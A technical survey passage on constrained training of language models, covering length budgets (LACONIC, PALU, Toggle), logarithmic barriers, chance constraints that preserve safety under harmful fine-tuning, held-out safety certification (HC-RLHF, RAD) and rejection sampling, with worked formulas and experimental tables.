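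$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\left(\lambda+\eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\Big),\,0,\,\Lambda\right).$$

The update uses the unclipped mean, so short responses lower the multiplier even though they earn no bonus.

The ceiling protects long correct answers. A correct response over the budget scores $1-\lambda(|y|-B)/B$, and a wrong response within it scores 0. The correct one wins as long as $\lambda<B/(|y|-B)$. The condition is strictest for the longest response that training allows, $L_{\max}$, which gives

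$$\Lambda=\frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}.$$

For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling on the multiplier is $2{,}000/2{,}000=1$. At that value, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.5. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a short wrong answer, so strictly speaking the multiplier should stay a little below the ceiling.

Clipping the cost changes the problem, and Liu and colleagues bound how much reward this can lose. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the average budget and $\pi^\sharp$ the policy to which idealised training converges, with a final multiplier $\lambda^\sharp$. Then

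$$R(\pi^*)-R(\pi^\sharp)\;\le\;\lambda^\sharp\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c]\;\le\;\frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}\cdot\frac{L_{\max}-B}{L_{\max}}=\frac{B}{L_{\max}} .$$

The second factor, the mean clipped cost, is largest when a policy gives only empty responses and responses of maximum length. For 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the bound is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy. DeepScaleR-1.5B starts at 51%, so the bound allows it to lose nearly all of its accuracy. The middle expression can be far smaller. With a final multiplier of 0.1 and a mean clipped cost of 0.2, it limits the loss to 2 points.

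Raising the maximum length to 32,000 tokens makes the final bound look better, at 6.25 points, but lowers the ceiling to 0.067. The convergence proof assumes that the ceiling is high enough to enforce the budget, which becomes less plausible as the ceiling falls. The proof also assumes that every policy update finds the exact optimum.

### Accuracy and length in the experiments

Liu and colleagues compared LACONIC with three earlier ways of controlling response length. L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck, trains a model to follow a token count that the user specifies. L1-Exact aims for that count, and L1-Max treats it as a maximum (*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, 2026). Efficient-Reasoning uses a length penalty with a fixed weight. ThinkPrune caps response length during training and tightens the cap in stages. The table gives averages over four sets of math problems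 for DeepScaleR-1.5B.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length cost | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact | 44.56% | 3,904 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.19% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 |

LACONIC has the best accuracy of the trained models. Only L1-Max uses fewer tokens, but with a budget of 1,500, LACONIC is more accurate than L1-Max and uses fewer tokens. LACONIC's margin over ThinkPrune is much smaller, at about half a point of accuracy and 357 tokens.

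Plain GRPO achieved 62% of LACONIC's reduction in response length. Training cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens, which favored finishing earlier even without a length cost. The multiplier produced the rest of the reduction and recovered most of the accuracy that GRPO lost.

Accuracy changed more on individual test sets than it did on average. It fell from 38.75% to 34.79% on AIME 2024 and from 51.94% to 48.96% on olympiad problems, but rose from 27.62% to 31.76% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. On three tests outside mathematics, LACONIC was 0.57 points less accurate than GRPO and used 44% fewer tokens.

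### How a model exceeds a budget it met in training

Liu and colleagues trained models with different token budgets, including one of 2,000. The mean output length settled near the budget each time during training, but every model exceeded its budget in the tests.

| Budget | Mean tokens, four test sets | Mean tokens, AIME 2024 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 3,976 | 50.28% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 3,803 | 49.11% |
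| 1,500 | 2,119 | 3,458 | 48.33% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 2,665 | 47.05% |

The constraint applies only to the mean over the training problems. The test average gives AIME the same weight as the easier MATH collection, so hard problems count for more than they did in training.

The cut-off on response length also affects whether the budget holds. In training, no response could count for more than about 4,000 tokens, but the tests allowed 32,000. Suppose 90% of responses take 1,700 tokens and the other 10% would take 10,000. The multiplier is then adjusted using a mean of 1,930 tokens, which is within the budget, but the mean without the cut-off is 2,530. A developer who wants the budget to hold in use should therefore train on the mix of problems that users will send, with the same maximum length as in use.

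*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a very similar method two months earlier, and its models also exceeded the target. Training and testing both allowed about 32,000 tokens, so the cut-off cannot be the reason. With a target of 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 12,042 on competition mathematics and 4,854 on general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy on the mathematics fell by 5.5 points.

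LEASH doesn't need LACONIC's ceiling formula because it clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the algorithm clips the result after subtracting the length penalty, so a long correct answer can never score below a wrong one. Wrong answers are already at −1, so the length penalty doesn't lower their score, which may be another reason the model's answers to hard problems stayed long.

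### Does the multiplier have to adapt?

Liu and colleagues also trained with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.05, using a budget of 1,000 tokens. With the two lower weights, responses stayed at about 3,400 and 2,900 tokens. The weight of 0.05 shortened them to 1,528 tokens but lowered accuracy to 41.53%. The adaptive multiplier reached a much higher accuracy, 47.05%, at almost the same length, 1,643 tokens. However, only three fixed weights were tried, and another might have done better.

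The evidence from LEASH is weaker. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was 2.4 points more accurate and used 11% fewer tokens with the adaptive multiplier than with a fixed weight. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a target of 8,000 tokens, the two methods gave nearly identical results, at 70.1% and 69.9% accuracy with just over 12,000 tokens each.

LACONIC was not sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, rates from 0.001 to 0.01 gave between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. But these runs capped the multiplier at 0.3 or 0.15, below the formula's 0.6, and a low cap limits the swings a high learning rate can cause.

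### A threshold on accuracy instead of length

To use LACONIC, a developer has to know how many tokens the task deserves. Gao and colleagues reverse the problem in their method, PALU. It looks for the smallest token budget $B_x$ for each training question $x$ at which the model still reaches a set accuracy $C$:

$$\min_{\pi,\,B_x}\; B_x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid \text{at most } B_x \text{ tokens}\big]\ge C .$$

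Gao and colleagues set $C$ to 0.8. In the Lagrangian, $\lambda$ now multiplies the shortfall in accuracy, so it rises when the model makes too many mistakes. They found the full method impractical and made three approximations.

They estimate each question's accuracy from the responses generated in the previous pass through the training data, so they don't need to generate new ones. They replace the gradually changing multiplier with a switch. If a question's accuracy is at least 0.8, its budget shrinks by a step $\alpha_x$. Otherwise, the budget returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. They base the step size on the lengths of the correct responses because the reward has no usable derivative with respect to the budget. In the main experiment, $\alpha_x$ is the difference between the longest and median lengths of the correct responses.

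Suppose seven of a question's eight responses are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,400, 2,800, 3,200, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens. The step is $6{,}000-3{,}200=2{,}800$. If the responses stayed the same, the budget would shrink from 16,000 to 13,200, 10,400, 7,600 and then 4,800. At 4,800, the two longest correct responses would no longer finish, accuracy would drop to five in eight, and the budget would jump back to 16,000. In actual training, the model also learns from the failures and starts to finish sooner.

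PALU samples eight responses per question, so a threshold of 0.8 requires at least seven to be correct. Questions that the model often gets wrong keep the full 16,000 tokens. The threshold determines which training questions get a smaller budget. It doesn't guarantee 80% accuracy on any set of questions, and the trained model solved 40.0% of AIME 2024.

Starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, PALU reduced the average response length on five sets of math problems from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 56.2%. In the same comparison, L1-Max reached 48.5% accuracy with 3,215 tokens, and ThinkPrune reached 51.2% with 4,877. ShorterBetter, which rewards closeness to a target length, cut responses to 2,211 tokens, but accuracy fell to 41.1%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much of PALU's accuracy gain came from ordinary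 training on mathematics.

LACONIC was also applied to this starting model, with a budget of 1,500 tokens. On the four benchmarks that both papers use, it reached 44.6% accuracy with 2,914 tokens, while PALU averaged 49.8% with 3,629. PALU had the advantage of a higher token limit in training, 16,000 compared with LACONIC's 4,000. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for robots, suggests that this matters, because a training limit of 4,000 substantially reduced that model's performance on complex reasoning. Its developers settled on 16,000.

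Gao and colleagues also trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic together. They compared PALU with a cap that shrank to 8,000 tokens and with a penalty for exceeding 8,000. For the smallest model, neither alternative shortened the answers to science questions, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens. PALU shortened them because it doesn't set a common target length for all questions. However, it depends on correct answers varying in length. If they were all equally long, cutting one token could reduce accuracy from 100% to zero.

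### Cutting generation off

Neither method limits the length of an individual response after training. A program can enforce this per-output constraint without any training by stopping generation at a fixed number of tokens. But a reasoning model gives its answer last, so a response cut off at the limit usually has no answer.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) trains models to reason about decisions. Without a length penalty in training, about a third of the responses failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. A penalty starting at 3,072 tokens reduced that share to about a tenth. A penalty starting at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of responses, but the model scored 52.9% on a benchmark of decision questions, compared with 61.7% without any penalty. The unpenalised model scored highest despite its many unfinished responses, so frequent cut-offs alone don't prove that a model reasons too much.

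Training and a cut-off work well together. By Markov's inequality, a model that averages 2,462 tokens per response can exceed 24,620 tokens in at most a tenth of its responses, and it usually does so in far fewer. A cut-off at 24,620 tokens guarantees the maximum length, and it truncates few responses if the prompts resemble those used to measure the average.

### Larger models in 2026

The largest model in the LACONIC experiments is Qwen3-8B. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it averaged 1,096, which was 46% fewer than after plain GRPO, and its accuracy was 52.23%, compared with 55.00% after plain GRPO. Developers of much larger models also restrict length during training, but the published methods use simpler rules than a learned multiplier.

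*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) trains a model with 35 billion parameters under a rule that favours shorter responses only among correct ones, and only on questions that the model already answers reliably. An answer can be wrong for many reasons, and penalising the length of wrong answers might discourage useful exploration. With the rule, responses were substantially shorter and rewards during training were about the same as without it.

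*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a related rule, Toggle, which its developers tested on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. Each problem's budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct responses at the start of training. A correct response over the budget gets no reward, the same as a wrong one, which LACONIC's ceiling is meant to prevent. Toggle reduces this problem by enforcing the budget only where the model's accuracy is above a threshold. It also suspends all budgets in alternate phases of training.

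The unrestricted phases address a problem that the Kimi developers call length-overfitting. Models trained under rigid budgets often could not use more tokens on hard problems that required them, and stopped reasoning early. Toggle reduced token use by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. This is a smaller reduction than LACONIC and PALU achieved on small models, but the starting models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

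*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with three modes of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty and maximum length. Users can select a longer mode for a hard problem, an option that a model trained to a single budget does not offer.

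## Barriers and limits on the rate of failure

A learned multiplier rises only after the model has exceeded the limit, and in most of the methods so far it controls only the mean cost. Some training methods replace the multiplier with a penalty that depends directly on the distance from the limit. Others limit a different quantity, such as the share of cases that get worse, or add a test on prompts not used in training.

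### The logarithmic barrier

Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss that training minimises, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and let $C(\theta)$ be the mean cost minus its threshold, so that the constraint reads $C(\theta)\le 0$. A logarithmic barrier adds $-\mu\log(-C)$ to the loss. This term changes little while the cost is well under the limit and grows without bound as the cost approaches it. Above the limit the logarithm has no value, which is a problem if the model violates the constraint when training starts. In *L3Ms*, Dhillon and colleagues therefore continue the curve as a straight line from a point just inside the limit:

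$$B_\mu(C)=\begin{cases}-\mu\log(-C) & \text{if } C\le-\mu^2,\\[2pt] C/\mu+\mu-\mu\log\mu^2 & \text{if } C>-\mu^2.\end{cases}$$

With $k$ constraints, training minimises $L+\frac1k\sum_i B_\mu(C_i)$. The gradient of each $C_i$ then has the weight

$$\hat\lambda_i=\frac{\mu}{k\,\max(-C_i,\;\mu^2)} ,$$

which takes the place of the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm doesn't have to learn this weight, because it follows from the current distance to the limit.

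In the earlier summariser example, the best achievable reward at a length of $w$ words is $\ln w$ and the limit is 20 words. With a barrier, the best length is $20/(1+\mu)$.

| $\mu$ | Length in words | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.1000 |
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 0.0550 |
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 0.0505 |
| 0.001 | 19.98 | 0.05005 |

As $\mu$ shrinks, the length approaches the limit from below and the multiplier approaches 0.05, the value that the learned multiplier reached only after overshooting. If the best summary has 12 words even without a penalty, it is about 8 words below the limit, so the multiplier is about $\mu/8$ and goes to zero as $\mu$ shrinks.

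Dhillon and colleagues start training with $\mu=1$ and lower it exponentially to $10^{-6}$. They can't simply start at $10^{-6}$, because a small step across the limit could then change the gradient enormously. At that value, the barrier is almost flat inside the limit and has a slope of a million beyond it. The textbook procedure is to find the minimum for each value of $\mu$ before lowering it, but they take only one gradient step at each value. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees convergence for a problem like theirs.

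Late in training, the barrier is practically a rectified penalty on the mean cost, like the one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. But its weight grows to $1/(k\mu)$, or 500,000 with two constraints, while that paper's experiments used 20. Each step follows either the task loss or the constraints, chosen by a coin flip, and the algorithm clips the gradient in both cases, which limits the damage such a large weight could do. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reused the same relaxed barrier.

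### Length ranges and helpfulness scores

Dhillon and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, with a lower and an upper limit on the mean length of its responses. An equally weighted sum of a reward for length and a reward for brevity would always be zero, so the usual way of combining rewards fails here unless someone tunes the weights. The task loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the responses in a held-out dataset. Dhillon and colleagues call this perplexity, although that word usually refers to its exponential.

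| Range for the mean, in tokens | Mean length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 50–75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75–100 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100–125 | 111.7 | 0.810 |
| 125–150 | 126.5 | 0.809 |

The mean fell within the required range for all ten ranges tested, and perplexity hardly changed. When asked who discovered the law of gravitation, a model trained for short responses named Newton and the century, while one trained for long responses also explained the law.

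The unconstrained model's mean of 121.6 tokens already lies between 100 and 125, so that range required no change. Training with the barrier still moved the mean to 111.7, close to the middle of the range, and perplexity rose slightly. In seven of the ten ranges, the mean ended within two tokens of the middle, where the opposing pushes from the barriers at the two ends balance. The barriers push even when no constraint is close to being violated. In the 100 to 125 range, a learned multiplier would have stayed at or near zero because the constraints were already met.

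Only the means had to fall within the range, so individual responses could still be far outside it. Dhillon and colleagues plot the individual lengths next to the limits, but no term in the training objective limits their spread. A developer who cares about individual responses could instead limit the share that fall outside the range.

Another experiment compared the barrier with a learned multiplier, which Dhillon and colleagues call min-max training. Two reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and each run required a minimum mean score on both. Both methods met the requirements, but perplexity was lower with the barrier (0.804 to 0.820) than with min-max training (at least 0.822). When the minimum was 3 on both scores, perplexity was 0.814 with the barrier and 0.822 with min-max training. The min-max models exceeded the required scores, which made them worse at the task.

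These differences are small given a standard deviation of 0.3 across test examples, and they may partly reflect tuning, since Dhillon and colleagues found min-max training extremely sensitive to the learning rate. If they do, the practical reason to use the barrier is that it has fewer settings to get wrong, though a developer still has to choose how fast $\mu$ falls.

### Limiting how many safe answers become less likely

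Fine-tuning a chatbot on new data can undo its safety training, even if the data are harmless. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab try to prevent this with a chance constraint. They keep a set of $n$ prompts $\tilde x_i$ with known safe answers $\tilde y_i$. The cost of each example is the rise in the model's loss on the safe answer since fine-tuning began:

$$\Delta_i(\theta)=\log\pi_{\theta_0}(\tilde y_i\mid\tilde x_i)-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid\tilde x_i),$$

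where $\theta_0$ are the parameters before fine-tuning. A rise of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less probable. At most a share $\alpha$ of the examples may have a rise above the threshold $\tau$. A limit on the average rise would not ensure this, as their Proposition 2.1 proves.

Gradient descent can't work with this count directly. Each example counts as 0 or 1, and a small change in the parameters usually leaves every example where it was, so the gradient is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never below it:

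$$g(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big)-\alpha\;\le\;0 .$$

Each example above the threshold adds at least 1 to the sum, so whenever this condition holds, the share of examples above the threshold is at most $\alpha$. The number $\beta$ sets how steep the ramp is.

The main experiments use $\tau=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$. Since $1+10(\Delta_i-0.1)=10\Delta_i$, the condition reduces to

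$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta_i,0)\le 0.005 .$$

This is still a constraint on an average. By Markov's inequality, a mean of at most 0.005 guarantees that no more than 5% of the examples exceed 0.1. Unlike in an ordinary average, an example whose safe answer became more likely counts as 0, so it can't offset the others. Peng and colleagues rectify harm scores for the same reason.

The guarantee makes the condition stricter than the chance constraint. If 4 examples in 100 have a rise of 0.2 and the rest have none, the violation rate is 4%, which the chance constraint allows, but the mean rise is 0.008, so the condition fails. At these settings, the method also gives no extra weight to the worst examples, because the ramp has the same slope for every example with a rise. With $\beta=100$, only examples with a rise above 0.09 would count.

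### Correcting the gradient at every step

To enforce the condition, Entesari and Fazlyab correct the direction of each training step. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L$. They look for the closest direction $d$ that satisfies

$$\nabla g(\theta)\cdot d\le-\kappa\,g(\theta).$$

If the model is exactly at the limit, $g$ may not increase. If there is slack, $g$ may increase, but only at a rate proportional to the slack. If the model is over the limit, $g$ has to fall. The solution has a closed form:

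$$d^*=-\nabla L-\lambda^*\,\nabla g,\qquad \lambda^*=\max\left(0,\;\frac{-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L+\kappa g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right).$$

Suppose there are two parameters, ordinary fine-tuning would move in the direction $(1,1)$, and $\nabla g=(2,0)$. At the limit, $\lambda^*=2/4=0.5$ and the corrected direction is $(0,1)$, so the correction removes only the part of the step that raises $g$. With enough slack that $\kappa g=-1$, $\lambda^*$ is 0.25 and the corrected direction is $(0.5,1)$.

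Here $\lambda^*$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, but the algorithm computes it from scratch at each step instead of learning it from past violations. This removes the lag that makes learned multipliers oscillate. The experiments set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate $\eta$. A step then changes $g$ by about $\eta\,\nabla g\cdot d$, which is at most $-g$, so a single step may use up all the slack if the constraint is satisfied and must remove the whole violation if it is not.

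This holds for exact gradients and small steps. But in the experiments, each step estimates $g$ from ten safety examples, and the optimiser, AdamW, rescales the corrected gradient before applying it. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a small buffer to the estimate of $g$ to allow for sampling errors. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds for the smallest model.

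They also solved the same problem with a learned multiplier. The two methods' accuracy on the new task differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The closed-form correction led to fewer harmful responses than the learned multiplier after training on news topics (32.4% against 34.6%) and arithmetic (30.3% against 38.0%), but slightly more after training on sentiment (31.7% against 31.1%).

### Three models under harmful fine-tuning

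The main experiments simulate a developer whose training data contain many harmful answers. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three chat models on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half from a task and half harmful. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). To measure harm, they generated responses to 700 new harmful prompts and counted the responses that a classifier gave a harm probability above 0.4.

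| Model and task | Harmful before | Harmful, plain | Harmful, constrained | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 35.0% | 54.5% | 34.0% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
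| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

Plain fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses by 11 to 29 percentage points. With the constraint, the share stayed within one point of its starting value in all nine cases. For Qwen-3.5-4B on sentiment, the share also stayed below its starting value when less of the data was harmful. As the harmful part of the data grew from 5% to 50%, the share rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint and from 42.5% to 54.6% without it.

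The constraint reduced accuracy most in arithmetic. Qwen-3.5-4B solved 17.0% of the problems before fine-tuning, 63.3% after plain fine-tuning, and only 26.7% after fine-tuning with the constraint. Some competing methods preserved safety equally well, but the models learned less. SafeLoRA, which edits the weights after fine-tuning, kept harmful responses at 35.8%, but the model solved only 13.5% of the problems. For Qwen-3.5-9B, SafeLoRA led to fewer harmful responses than the constrained method on all three tasks, but lower accuracy on two.

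### Stored answers and new text

The cost in this method is the loss on fixed safe answers, and training never scores text the model generates. The chance constraint therefore limits the share of stored examples that get worse, not the violation rate of the model's responses. Entesari and Fazlyab report harm scores and accuracy but not the share of examples above $\tau$, so their results don't show whether the 5% limit held.

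Their own results show how far the loss can diverge from harm. The initial safety training directly raised the probability of safe answers, using the same 5,000 answers that later served in the constraint. It reduced harmful responses from 43.0% to 35.0% for Qwen-3.5-4B, but increased them for the other two models, from 43.4% to 54.6% and from 55.3% to 78.6%. The constraint then preserved this worse behaviour because it only compares the model with its starting point.

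Starting from a safer model did not prevent harmful responses from increasing. Entesari and Fazlyab applied their method to models that had already gone through a different safety training method, Antibody. During constrained fine-tuning on sentiment, the rate of harmful responses from Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 20.4% to 37.8%, above the 34.0% they obtained from the less safe starting model. They suggest that the loss doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and that such a model might need tighter settings.

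Adjusting the tolerated share $\alpha$ doesn't control the rate of harmful responses either. On the sentiment task, that rate stayed between 30.0% and 32.0% as $\alpha$ rose from 1% to 20%, with no clear trend. Entesari and Fazlyab propose scoring the model's own responses in future work, which would bring the constraint closer to what a user sees.

Hounie and colleagues also constrain stored examples, but they give each one its own limit and multiplier instead of tolerating a share of failures. The multiplier for a mislabelled or impossible example could then grow indefinitely. To prevent this, they let each example exceed its limit by a slack $u_i$ and add $\beta u_i^2$ to the loss. At the solution, the slack equals the example's multiplier divided by $2\beta$, so the examples that are hardest to satisfy get the most slack. This makes the constraint soft, and an example can still exceed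 its original limit wherever its multiplier is above zero.

### A test on held-out prompts

A constraint can hold on the training prompts and fail on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the model on the rest. It then generates responses to the held-out prompts and scores them with the cost model. If $\bar c$ is the mean of the $m$ scores and $s$ their standard deviation, the model passes when

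$$\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\le\tau .$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$ and a large test set. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the original model.

To make a pass likely, training uses a stricter limit than the test. The mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must be at most $\tau$, which training enforces with a learned multiplier. The standard deviation term penalises responses in proportion to the squared distance of their cost from the mean, which narrows the spread of costs. This may also lower the violation rate, which the test doesn't measure.

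Under the theorem, the algorithm returns a model whose true mean cost is above the limit with probability at most $\delta$. Because this guarantee covers only the mean, a model can pass with a very high violation rate. The chatbot mentioned earlier has a mean cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70, and roughly 49% of its responses would be over a limit of 0. With 4,000 test prompts, the margin is $1.28\times16.70/\sqrt{4000}\approx0.34$. The upper bound on the mean is therefore −0.24, so the chatbot passes.

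The 90% confidence also applies to the procedure rather than to each model that passes. If a developer tested 100 models and every one was slightly over the limit, about ten might pass by chance, and all of those would be unsafe. Retraining a model until it passes on the same test prompts would weaken the guarantee further.

The theorem also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for 4,000 prompts. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption if the costs have known bounds, but it needs a larger margin, about 1.7 for costs that span 100 points. The theorem further assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that users who rephrase requests to evade the safeguards would break this assumption, so the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

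HC-RLHF can certify a mean cost below 0, but that threshold doesn't correspond to a line annotators drew between safe and unsafe responses. Its cost model is trained only on rankings, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF.

In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B at $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. Every candidate passed its test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would catch a bad model. With Llama3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues tested five thresholds from 0 to −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. A GPT-4-family judge compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

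The same kind of test could certify an upper limit on the violation rate if the developer replaced each cost with 1 when it exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. With 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points, so if 3% of outputs in the test exceeded the threshold, the test would certify a violation rate of at most 4.7% for prompts of the same kind.

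### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

RAD, the 2026 method of Chittepu and colleagues, compares the trained model's costs with the reference model's at each quantile. With $Q_\pi(q)$ for the cost that a share $q$ of the trained model's responses do not exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for the same quantile of the reference model, the constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa .$$

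The weights $w(q)$ average 1 and set which quantiles matter most.

With equal weights, a model can meet the required improvement even if its worst responses become much worse, as long as its ordinary responses improve enough. Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses cost 0 and 10% cost 10, while the trained model's costs for the same shares are −12 and 30. The total improvement counts only reductions in cost, so it is $0.9\times12=10.8$, which meets a requirement of $\kappa=10$. If the weights count only the worst tenth, the improvement is 0 and the model fails the requirement.

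The weighted mean cost falls by the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations. Meeting the constraint therefore guarantees a fall of $\kappa$ only if no quantile with a positive weight gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges. RAD doesn't enforce this, and it has no test on held-out prompts like the one in HC-RLHF. It also keeps a learned multiplier and estimates the quantiles from the responses in each training batch.

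If every quantile improves and the weights are equal, RAD's constraint is the same as a limit on the mean. The reference model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, had a mean cost of about 0, so $\kappa=10$ corresponds to a limit of −10, the same limit Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF. Any advantage over Safe RLHF should then come from the weights, and the results broadly fit this. The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's responses as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's and 92% of equal-weight RAD's. Weighting only the worst tenth raised the share to 97%, and three weightings that favoured the tail less strongly reached 96%. A version that targeted only the 90th percentile did worse than Safe RLHF, at 88%, and varied widely between runs.

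The version with weights on the worst tenth had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, a combination that a limit on the mean could not have required. It also scored lower on helpfulness.

These figures come from the same cost model that guided training, on test prompts from the same dataset. Chittepu and colleagues also tested a different kind of prompt, using HarmBench, a collection of requests designed to elicit harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version of RAD whose weights rise exponentially towards the tail was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons, more harmful in 19.9%, and tied in the rest. With equal weights, RAD was less harmful in 38.0% and more harmful in 39.8%.

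## Rejecting outputs that exceed the threshold

After the best RAD runs, the cost model still classified 3% of responses as unsafe. A developer who can run the cost model while the chatbot is in use can also use rejection sampling, which means drawing a response, measuring its cost, and releasing it only if the cost is at most $\tau$. Otherwise, the program discards the response and either draws another or gives no answer.

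The check enforces a constraint on each output, whatever the prompt or model, because every response must pass it before reaching the user. But it limits only the measured cost, so a harmful response that the scorer rates as harmless still gets through.

Rejection also changes the model's behaviour as little as the limit allows. Let $Z$ be the pass rate, the probability that a single response to prompt $x$ meets the threshold. The program releases an acceptable response $y$ on draw $k$ if the first $k-1$ draws failed and draw $k$ produced $y$. The total probability of releasing $y$ is therefore

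$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-Z)^{k-1}\,\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{Z}.$$

This is the model's own distribution, conditioned on passing. If one acceptable response was 100 times as likely as another before, it still is. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call this distribution $g$ and show that every distribution $p$ without violations satisfies

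$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,g)-\log Z .$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $p=g$, so $g$ is the closest to the original model of all distributions that never break the limit. If the program instead collects several passing responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the output still always stays within the limit, but its distribution changes.

Rejection can solve the version of the Safe RLHF problem that limits the cost of each output. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ for responses within the limit and assigns zero probability to responses over it. A developer can therefore train on the reward alone and reject responses over the limit afterwards.

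In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, a limit of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a model trained on the reward alone chooses A 99.2% of the time. A exceeds the limit, so the program rejects it, and 88% of the released answers are B and 12% are C. No penalty weight made B the most likely answer. But the program needs about 132 draws per released answer, because the reward favours A. If the developer first trains with the penalty weight of 0.256, the program needs only 1.3 draws per released answer, but only 36% of the released answers are B.

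### How many draws it takes

If each draw passes with probability $Z$, the program needs an average of $1/Z$ draws per released response, and $N$ independent draws all fail with probability $(1-Z)^N$. With a pass rate of 0.7, eight draws all fail about 7 times in 100,000. If the pass rate is 0.01, a hundred draws all fail 37% of the time, and reducing that to one in a thousand takes 688 draws. The model has to write most of the discarded responses in full, unless a scorer can judge unfinished ones.

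These figures assume that the draws are independent. If the model always picks the most likely token, every draw is the same response, so drawing again is pointless.

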